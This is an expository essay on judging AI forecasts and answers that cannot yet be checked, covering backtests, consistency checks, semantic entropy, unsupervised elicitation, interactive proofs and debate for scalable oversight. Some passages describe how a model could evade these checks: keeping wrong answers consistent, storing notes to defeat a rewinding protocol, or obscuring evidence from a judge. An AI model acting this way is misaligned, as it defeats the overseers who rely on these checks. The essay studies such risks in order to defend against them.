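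Someone who asks an AI system about their own company's plans has no market price to give it. They need the system's record on questions that had no market price, and probably a version of Dawid's test restricted to cases where the system disagreed with the crowd.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Developers often don't want to wait even a few weeks, so they backtest, giving a system only the information available at some past date and asking about events that have since happened. Paleka and colleagues found several ways the answers leak into these tests.

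The choice of questions can reveal their answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can infer that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have settled until 2026. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set, and at least 10 percent in another, revealed their answers by settling early. When developers write questions afterwards from news reports, the questions tend to be about things that happened, because that is mostly what news covers. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in one such set.

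Search engines also leak information about later events into searches limited to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to dates before 2020, and pages about American politics ranked near the top. The date had no special link with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages carry the wrong date, while others are old but rank highly because of what happened later.

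A model's stated training cutoff also doesn't guarantee that it hasn't seen later outcomes, because developers give the date as a rough guide and may add later data. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem either. It cautions against trusting the published claims that AI matched superforecasters, since most of them relied on backtests whose results nobody had reliably reproduced on live questions.

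Paleka and colleagues don't prove that leaks inflated any particular result, and careful backtests can predict live performance reasonably well. AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest and then 0.100 on 64 live questions, though that is a small sample and the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. Backtests are most useful for choosing between versions of a system before a live test. They offer little help in measuring long-range skill, because backtesting ten-year forecasts requires a model with no information from the past ten years.

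### From short-range records to long-range trust

Someone who relies on a ten-year forecast usually has only short-range results to judge it by. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some of the few data on how well that works. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last outcomes were known in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the forecast period lengthened, and it fell faster on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

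A short-range record is therefore some evidence of long-range skill, at least on topics where knowledge visibly helps. But Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and describes the study's samples as small and its schedule as rushed. A system could predict next month's inflation well, because recent figures are a good guide, and still have no skill at predicting inflation in 2036.

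A good record on most subjects can also hide a weakness in one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Its example is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. Misses in the same direction year after year are stronger evidence, although Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. This matters for long-range trust because most forecasts about the 2030s depend on how fast AI improves.

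### Questions that never settle

Some questions stay open no matter how long anyone waits. Nobody can observe what last year's inflation would have been under the interest rates that the central bank rejected. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened if somebody had followed advice they turned down, such as an AI system's recommendation to grant a loan.

A forecaster can try to make such questions answerable by attaching a condition. "If the government requires face masks, how many people will die?" can be scored if the government requires them, and is dropped if it doesn't. But even if forecasters accurately predict deaths both with and without the requirement, the difference doesn't measure the effect of masks, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure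 that masks save lives may correctly predict more deaths with the requirement than without it. A user who trusted these accurate forecasts as a guide to policy would choose wrongly.

Alexander describes a possible test of AI on causal questions. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows from each choice. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Applying the game results to the world would again require a bridging assumption, that performance drops about as much from ordinary to causal questions in the game as it does in the world.

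### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, and their actions can change what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this by making the data after a model's release depend on the model itself. In the paper, a model is stable if it is still the best predictor of the data that people's reactions to it produce.

A forecast can stay accurate after people act on it and still do harm. Suppose many depositors follow an AI system's forecasts about a bank. If the system puts the chance of failure below 50 percent, depositors leave their money in and the true chance is 5 percent. If it puts the chance at 50 percent or more, they withdraw and the true chance is 99 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 99 percent are therefore both calibrated, and trust in either would match how often such forecasts come true. The 99 percent forecast has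 the better expected Brier score, 0.0099 against 0.0475, because a bank in a panic is easier to predict. Training a system only to lower this score would reward it for causing the collapse.

Conversely, a useful warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bridge has an 80 percent chance of failing this year, but the owner will repair it if the published forecast is 50 percent or higher, which would cut the chance to 1 percent. No published forecast can be calibrated, because a forecast of 80 percent leads to the repair and then looks badly wrong, while any forecast below 50 percent leaves the chance of failure at 80 percent.

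The forecaster could say "80 percent if nobody repairs the bridge", but that forecast can't be scored once the owner repairs it. Or an evaluator could keep the forecasts secret until the outcomes arrive, as Metaculus does with its professionals' forecasts during a tournament. Those forecasts can be scored without anyone's reaction to them changing the outcome, but people who use a system for advice need to know how reliable it is when they follow it.

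### Who declares the result

Someone also has to decide how each question turned out. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions. Paleka and colleagues mention repeated mistaken or disputed rulings on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. They also report that an AI search tool settled 1 to 5 percent of questions wrongly.

Even a few wrong rulings distort the record of a very reliable system. Suppose a system says 99 percent and is right 99 percent of the time, while the judge reverses one result in twenty at random. The record will show

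0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941

so the system seems overconfident, and could improve its score by saying 94 percent. A system that is more accurate than its judge will therefore look worse than it is, and training against the judge's rulings would teach it to reproduce the judge's error rate.

Tetlock and colleagues describe the ideal question as one that a clairvoyant could answer without asking what the words mean. For example, their question about nuclear weapons was whether a country would officially declare that it had them and back the declaration with a test explosion, so a country could have the weapons and still count as a "no". Advice is harder to judge than a forecast. If a company follows an AI system's strategy and sales rise by 3 percent, the manager who chose the system may call that a success, while a rival may credit the economy. They could avoid some of the argument by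 agreeing in advance on a claim such as "sales will rise by at least 5 percent by June" and on someone with no stake in the answer to judge it.

### Outcomes that come too late

Waiting for outcomes works when people can survive the bad ones and learn from them. A catastrophe that shows trust was misplaced may also remove the chance to correct the mistake.

A clean record says little in the meantime. Suppose an AI system carries a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of at least one disaster in T years, if the years are independent, is

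1 − (1 − 0.01)^T

A 1 percent yearly risk of disaster comes to 63 percent over a century. But over the first ten years it is only about 10 percent, so nine times out of ten the people in charge would see no disaster in that time, just as they would if the system were perfectly safe. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level takes about 300 years without a disaster.

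Average scores can hide this kind of weakness too. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 events with a 50 percent chance and 50 with a 5 percent chance. The first predicts the rare events perfectly but has no special skill on the others, for a Brier score of about 0.125. The second has no special skill on the rare events but is moderately good on the others, and scores about 0.1. The second ranks higher because its score is lower, although someone worried about disasters would much prefer the first.

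### Nearer questions as stand-ins

One remedy is to score people on near-term questions that bear on the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the near-term questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. The near-term record therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's long-run forecasts.

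Near-term questions may not help decide between two views when both imply much the same for the next few years. Suppose a user thinks a long-range claim is as likely true as false, and that some event by 2028 has a 60 percent chance if the claim is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. If the event happens, the user's confidence in the claim should rise from 50 to 60 percent. Several such events would raise it further if they were independent. But the 60 and 40 percent figures are judgements that no one can check until the long-range question is settled. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive for existential risks.

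### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose a way to reward careful answers when no outcome will ever arrive. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and reach the best available answer, each forecaster does best by doing the same.

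Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the outcomes, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and both groups did better than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, adds that the reciprocal scoring group spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the group scored against the outcomes. The review also considers the experiment closer to a related method that scores forecasts against a stand-in for the outcome than to true reciprocal scoring.

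In a second study, groups of superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American government policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. The groups converged, and Karger and colleagues think the ranking holds up in hindsight. No one can check it against the outcome, because nobody observed the same pandemic without each policy. Most of the evidence for the method therefore comes from the first study, and applying that evidence to the second assumes that people work as honestly on questions that will never be resolved as on those that might be.

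Forecasters can also agree because none of them did the work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, or all answer zero. In either case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

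The method also gives forecasters a reason to suppress what only they know. Someone who has read an important article that the other group hasn't seen does better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large group is unlikely to miss such an article. If each of 50 people on the other side has a 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. This answer holds only if the others can find and understand the same evidence. An AI system that could draw correct conclusions no other forecaster could reach would score best by predicting what the others would say.

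## Checking a model's answers against each other

We can see today that two forecasts about 2036 contradict each other, even though we can't yet check either against the outcome. If a system gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure is wrong, because a team must get through the group stage to win. A consistency check tests whether several answers can all be true together, without requiring us to know which are true. It therefore suggests a definition of calibrated trust in which our confidence in a system should increase with the consistency of its answers to related questions.

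### Questions whose true answers are related

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a method for systems whose individual answers nobody can judge. A tester looks for questions x₁, x₂, … that stand in some relation R, chosen so that their true answers y₁, y₂, … must stand in a relation S:

R(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ S(y₁, y₂, …)

The tester then asks the system the questions and checks whether its answers satisfy S. People must be able to verify both relations, but nobody has to know the true answers. If the answers violate S, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

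Chess engines play far better than any human, so people can see who wins a game but can't reliably judge an engine's evaluation of a single position. They can still check whether its evaluations agree where the rules of chess say they should. If a board has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or reflecting the position makes no difference to the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 200,000 random positions with the engine Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotation or reflection changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20 percent of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move, but after the testers played it, Leela's estimate of that player's winning chances fell from 68 percent to zero. Giving the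 engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold.

For forecasting, they used four relations and scaled each violation from 0 to 1. These are the shares of tests in which the violation exceeded 0.2:

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
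| Sports records and running totals never move backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the first relation fell to 2.9 percent, but strong violations on reworded questions rose to 17.3 percent. A system can therefore do better on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

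Testers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then asked again with only the criminal records changed. In 78 cases the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. The testers could tell that the model had made a mistake in these cases without deciding who deserved bail.

Software testers call the same idea metamorphic testing, which Tsong Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. A tester who doesn't know the cosine of 1.2 can still check that a program gives the same result for 1.2 and −1.2. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) recommends the method for software built on language models, because developers now start from a ready-made model and usually have no examples with known answers to test it with. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of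 replacing a word with a synonym, which should not change whether a program classifies a text as positive.

Relations between pieces of text are less exact than relations between cosines, since replacing a word with a synonym can change the tone of a sentence. Even a failed check therefore does not prove that the model made an error. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual review of 937 violations, of which only about 60 percent were real faults.

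### Betting against a forecaster

A tester needs some way to add up different kinds of contradiction. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure the profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60 percent chance of winning an election. At those odds, an opponent can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the Democrat loses, and another 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the Republican loses. At least one of them must lose, so the opponent spends 80 cents and gets back at least a dollar.

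Paleka and colleagues checked forecasts against ten consistency rules, using questions whose outcomes were already known, to find out whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. On one set of questions, violations of the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasters. On another set, the correlation was −0.36 for violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Part of any positive correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

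They then adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove the contradictions. This made the forecaster more consistent on the relations they had used, but not reliably more accurate. For example, if a forecaster gives rain 60 percent and no rain 60 percent, moving both to 50 removes the contradiction whether the true chance of rain is 50 percent or 5. A forecaster who answers "50 percent" to everything passes several of the checks, but fails the rule for conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A mixture of checks is therefore harder to pass by accident.

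The simplest contradictions are becoming rarer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled nested and mutually exclusive events correctly. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found violations in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search. Moving its forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. Training a second model to revise groups of related forecasts, using the reasoning behind each, cut violations by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by 2.7 percent. The training also rewarded accuracy on settled questions, so the larger gain doesn't show that consistency alone makes forecasts more accurate.

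*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) shows that a single calculation can check a set of answers against everything the laws of probability imply for them. It relies on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that a set of probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a loss to whoever offers those odds. The calculation searches for a combination that does guarantee a loss. Andrews stresses that even if there is none, the distribution behind the answers could still be a terrible one.

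### A program that is consistently wrong

A small program shows why a complete test of consistency can miss an error entirely. Suppose a program P should multiply any whole number by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. The correct function is linear, meaning that for all x and y

P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y)

where both sides are remainders after division by 101. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this into a standard test: pick x and y at random, call the program on x, y and x + y, and see whether the equation holds. The test needs only three calls, and Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, notes that no test can use fewer.

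Suppose the program multiplies by 5 instead. For x = 20 and y = 30 it returns 100 and 49, which add up to 149, or 48 after subtracting 101. For 50 it returns 250 − 202, also 48. The equation holds for this pair and every other, even though the program is wrong on 100 of the 101 possible inputs. Knowing one correct value, P(1) = 7, is enough to expose the error, because the program returns 5.

A program that passes many random checks very probably agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs. But all 101 linear functions here, one for each multiplier from 0 to 100, pass the checks, so a program's consistency doesn't show that it is close to the right one.

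A program that returned 5x everywhere except at 1, where it returned 7, would pass the comparison with the known value and fail only about 3 percent of the linearity checks. Lecture notes from MIT describe a remedy called self-correction, which finds the value at x by adding P(y) to P(x − y) for many random choices of y and taking the most common sum. If the program differs from a linear function on at most an eighth of inputs, each sum matches that function's value at x at least three quarters of the time. For x = 1, nearly every sum would be 5, so comparing the result with the known value of 7 would reveal the error.

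Consistency therefore helps a great deal when one answer is also known, because linearity leaves only the multiplier undetermined. Other laws leave much more undetermined. For example, countless distributions over the events of the next decade satisfy the laws of probability, and knowing how one event turned out would rule out few of them.

### What a passed check is worth

Let p be the chance, before any check, that a source is right, and q the chance that a wrong source gives consistent answers anyway. A right source always passes, if the relation is exact. By Bayes' rule,

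P(right | consistent) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.5, the result is 0.91 if q is 0.1 and 0.53 if q is 0.9. A program that is certain to be linear but may have the wrong multiplier has q = 1, so the result is p, and passing the check is no evidence that the program is correct.

More checks of the same type raise confidence only up to a limit. Suppose four in five faulty programs return scattered numbers and one in five uses the wrong multiplier. Enough linearity checks will catch nearly all the scattered ones and none of the others, so q settles at 0.2. If p is 0.5, confidence should then rise no higher than 0.83, however many checks the program passes.

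The formula requires a value for q, which a tester can estimate on checkable tasks by measuring what share of known wrong answers pass. Using that estimate for an uncheckable task relies on the approach's bridging assumption, that errors there are about as likely to contradict each other as errors on the checkable tasks.

q probably rises as systems become more capable. A weak system makes unrelated mistakes, which tend to contradict each other. A strong one is more likely to err by consistently applying a wrong view of the subject, as the program with the wrong multiplier does. It may also work out which related questions a tester could ask and keep its answers consistent. Training for consistency raises q more directly, because it rewards a system for removing a contradiction even if it does so by changing the right answer to match the wrong one.

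Greater capability usually raises p as well, so the final figure need not fall. The formula gives 0.91 with p = 0.9 and q = 0.9, and also with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. But in the first case the check raises confidence by only one percentage point, so nearly all the trust depends on the initial 0.9, which has to be justified some other way.

### Asking the same question many times

The cheapest consistency check is to ask one question repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and computes

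H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03, using natural logarithms. A high value is a reason for distrust even when the user has no idea of the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues intended the method to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It misses errors that the model repeats. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models learn from human writing and state with confidence. The method scored 0.58 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

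Models often repeat the same error. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, asked each question ten times, gave an identical output every time for about 12 percent of its hallucinations. The paper suggests training models to vary their answers more when they are unsure, which would lower q. In some datasets, according to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong.

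*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) gives evidence that q rises with scale. It counts an error as self-consistent if 15 random answers all have the same meaning as the model's preferred one. Across nine model sizes, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If a small model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and a large one makes 15, with 10 self-consistent in each case, q rises from 0.25 to 0.67. For one Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting inconsistent errors but 0.46, worse than guessing, at detecting self-consistent ones. Different models seldom shared these self-consistent errors, which is a reason to compare models with each other as well.

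Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, so Tan and colleagues could not say what causes this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolates one cause, writing out reasoning before answering. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without this step, so Althoubi could change it and nothing else. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, which is close to q for a check that compares two answers. This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger of two models.

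Reasoning also made the models right more often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems that a model answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37 to 14 percent. So a user has better grounds for trusting the reasoning model overall, but agreement among its answers is weaker evidence about any answer that might be wrong.

### Coherence as a training signal

Developers can also use coherence to produce answers instead of only testing them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts with a pile of unmarked claims, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and looks for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest score:

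score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn and has the model predict it from all the others. Mutual predictability is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea, such as whether the arithmetic is correct. The count of contradictions rules out trivial solutions, such as labeling everything true, because two different answers to one problem can't both be right. The number α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the contradiction count. The search begins with a few random labels and adds or changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the combined score. The developers then train the model on the final labels.

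When checking mathematics solutions, models trained this way were right 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent for models trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent. The most relevant test for uncheckable tasks was guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, which people do badly. Human annotators were right 60 percent of the time, while the method reached about 80 percent, the same as training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched a version trained on production-quality human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and code.

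Coherence can work this well when the model already has a clear idea of what the developers want. To show what happens when it doesn't, Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentions the sun and asked the method to find it. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem singles out the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this condition, in which such methods succeed when the model's starting assumptions already approximate the data well.

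In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on data where features other than truth were also prominent. When they added a note to each mathematics problem saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On political claims, nearly all methods produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning more closely than their factual correctness, even though the prompt asked about correctness. The methods were also about as confident on statements of political values, which have no right answer, as on mathematics.

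Canavan and colleagues could see the failure in these tests because they had the correct labels. They warn that on a task no one can check, a method could fail unnoticed until it caused serious harm. The failure would be especially hard to notice if the method had settled on "what an informed person would believe" instead of "what is true". The two ideas are equally coherent and give the same labels wherever people know the answer, so the method would pass every test that people could mark and then repeat human mistakes on the questions where they wanted help.

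### Thermometers without a standard of temperature

Physicists once had to choose between thermometers without knowing the true temperatures. By the nineteenth century they could mark 0 and 100 degrees on any thermometer, at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the instruments disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one with water read 26, according to figures from Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) that appear in lecture notes, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, a physicist would need to know the true temperatures, and would already need a reliable thermometer to measure them.

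In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type still agreed when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers that he filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Regnault assumed that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, so thermometers that disagree can't all be right, and he chose air thermometers for high temperatures.

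Regnault's test showed that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct (Granados Mateo, 2026, *How scientists made temperature measurable*). The notes from NYU describe a case with several types of thermometer, where those of the same type agree with one another but differ from those of other types. Regnault's test could not have distinguished between these types, just as the linearity test cannot distinguish multiplying by 5 from multiplying by 7.

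The test was still good evidence because q was probably low. Glass also expands with heat, so using a different glass alters a mercury thermometer's reading, and the instrument has no way to compensate. Someone testing an AI system can do the same by varying whatever might cause an error, such as the wording of the question or the documents the system reads, instead of only repeating the question. But a language model can compensate, because it may recognise the same question under a new wording, and its developers may have trained it to answer both versions alike.

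Physicists eventually had better grounds for trusting gas thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature scale, and his experiments with James Joule connected that scale to the behaviour of real gases. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and then correct the standard with what they have learned. Someone could treat an AI system's consistent answers the same way, as a provisional basis for further work. But the corrections in physics came from experiments, and an answer that no experiment or later event ever bears on would stay provisional.

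## Cross-examination and debate before a weaker judge

A system that sees all of a tester's questions can keep its answers consistent even when they are wrong. One remedy is to question witnesses separately. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders swear they saw her with a lover under a tree. Daniel asks each elder alone what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other says an oak. Daniel wasn't there, but he can tell the elders are lying because honest witnesses would have named the same tree.

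This suggests defining trust in an answer as calibrated when it matches how often answers that survive questioning are right. As with consistency checks, that frequency depends on q, the chance that a wrong source passes anyway. A tester can usually only estimate q, but computer scientists have designed forms of questioning with a provable upper limit on q that holds however skilled the source is at lying.

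### Witnesses who cannot communicate

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It is sound if no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim. That maximum chance, called the soundness error, is the upper limit on q. If a claim is as likely to be true as false and the soundness error is 1/3, a verifier who accepts the claim should be at least 75 percent confident in it. Ten independent rounds cut the error to 1 in 59,049, and more rounds can bring the verifier as close to certainty as it likes.

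In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson studied proofs with several provers, who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during questioning. Suppose two provers, Ann and Ben, claim to have coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. The map has 1,000 borders, and the verifier doesn't want to read the whole colouring. If the verifier asked only Ann for the colours of two neighbouring regions, she could always answer "red and blue", even if no valid colouring existed.

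So the verifier picks a border at random, asks Ann for the colours on both sides, and asks Ben for the colour of just one of the two regions. Ben doesn't know which border the verifier picked, so his answers amount to one fixed colouring of the map. If no valid colouring exists, Ben's must have the same colour on both sides of at least one border. Ann has to give two different colours there, so she contradicts Ben about at least one of the regions. The verifier therefore has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching them in each round, and they have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping after 10,000 rounds. Better protocols need far fewer questions because they make the provers store their answers in an error-correcting code, a redundant format in which a lie about one region changes many entries.

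A verifier with limited time can use one prover to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, a class called PSPACE. Adding a second prover, kept separate from the first, lets it also check claims whose full proofs would be exponentially long, too long for it to read.

### Rewinding a model

Someone who runs an AI model can cross-examine it without a second witness. They can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, and the model won't remember the first question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a protocol for conclusions that depend on many small judgements. It treats the source of those judgements, such as a human expert, as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question.

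Suppose a model has judged 10,000 passages in a company's records and concludes that the company broke a law. An expert could judge any one passage but has no time for all of them. The protocol has four steps:

1. The model fixes a record of its 10,000 judgements and of the reasoning from them to its conclusion, stored in an error-correcting code.
2. The verifier reads a few places in the record to check that the judgements do lead to the conclusion.
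3. The verifier picks some passages at random, reads the model's judgements of them, and asks the expert about the same passages.
4. The verifier accepts the conclusion if every check passes.

Before each reading, the verifier restores the model to its state just after it fixed the record. Otherwise the model could adapt its answers to the verifier's earlier questions.

The protocol works only if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when up to some fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. If ε is 0.1, a model with a false conclusion must have falsified more than 1,000 of the 10,000 judgements. The chance that 18 random passages include none of these is at most 0.9^18, or 15 percent. The expert would need to judge only 18 passages even if there were ten million. Taking into account the other ways to cheat, Guan and colleagues prove that the soundness error is at most 1/3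 per run, and repeated runs reduce it.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier as the oracle, which guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels. The model's conclusion was the majority verdict over as many as 67 million such views. The verifier needed a median of about 76 guesses, with a soundness error of about one in a trillion. The experiment tested only the protocol's efficiency. They chose images for which the majority was robust, and they note that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority by sampling views without a prover.

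The guarantee fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, so an AI agent with access to files or the internet could defeat it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that it also doesn't cover conclusions that depend on every judgement, because a verifier would have to check them all. They consider robustness to errors a natural requirement when people supply the judgements, since people make mistakes. But the protocol shows only that a conclusion follows from what the expert would say. If the expert misjudges most passages of a certain kind, the verifier will accept a wrong conclusion.

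### One model questioned by another

Cohen and colleagues tried a less formal kind of questioning in *LM vs LM* (2023). One language model made a factual claim, and another asked it follow-up questions to find contradictions. This detected factual errors substantially better than earlier methods. But it tests whether the first model's answers are consistent with each other, so it can miss an error that fits the rest of them.

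In a setup researchers call consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks it questions. People who question a chatbot before accepting its answer are in a similar position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse than when they heard two models argue for opposite answers, and many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

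### How a debate narrows a dispute

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second model that argues the other side. Suppose model A has added up 1,024 invoices for a judge who has time to read only one:

1. A claims that the total is $500,000.
2. B claims that this is wrong.
3. A gives one total for the first 512 invoices and another for the rest, which must add up to $500,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these is wrong too. B points to it, and A splits that half again.
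4. After ten rounds one invoice is left. The judge reads it and declares a winner.

If A is honest, every figure B can challenge is correct, so A wins. If A lied, B can trace the error to a false claim about a single invoice. Even with a million invoices, this would take only 20 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in general, the judge has to inspect very little of a debate.

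Models can narrow other disputes in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step of the function, then to how a software library behaves, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

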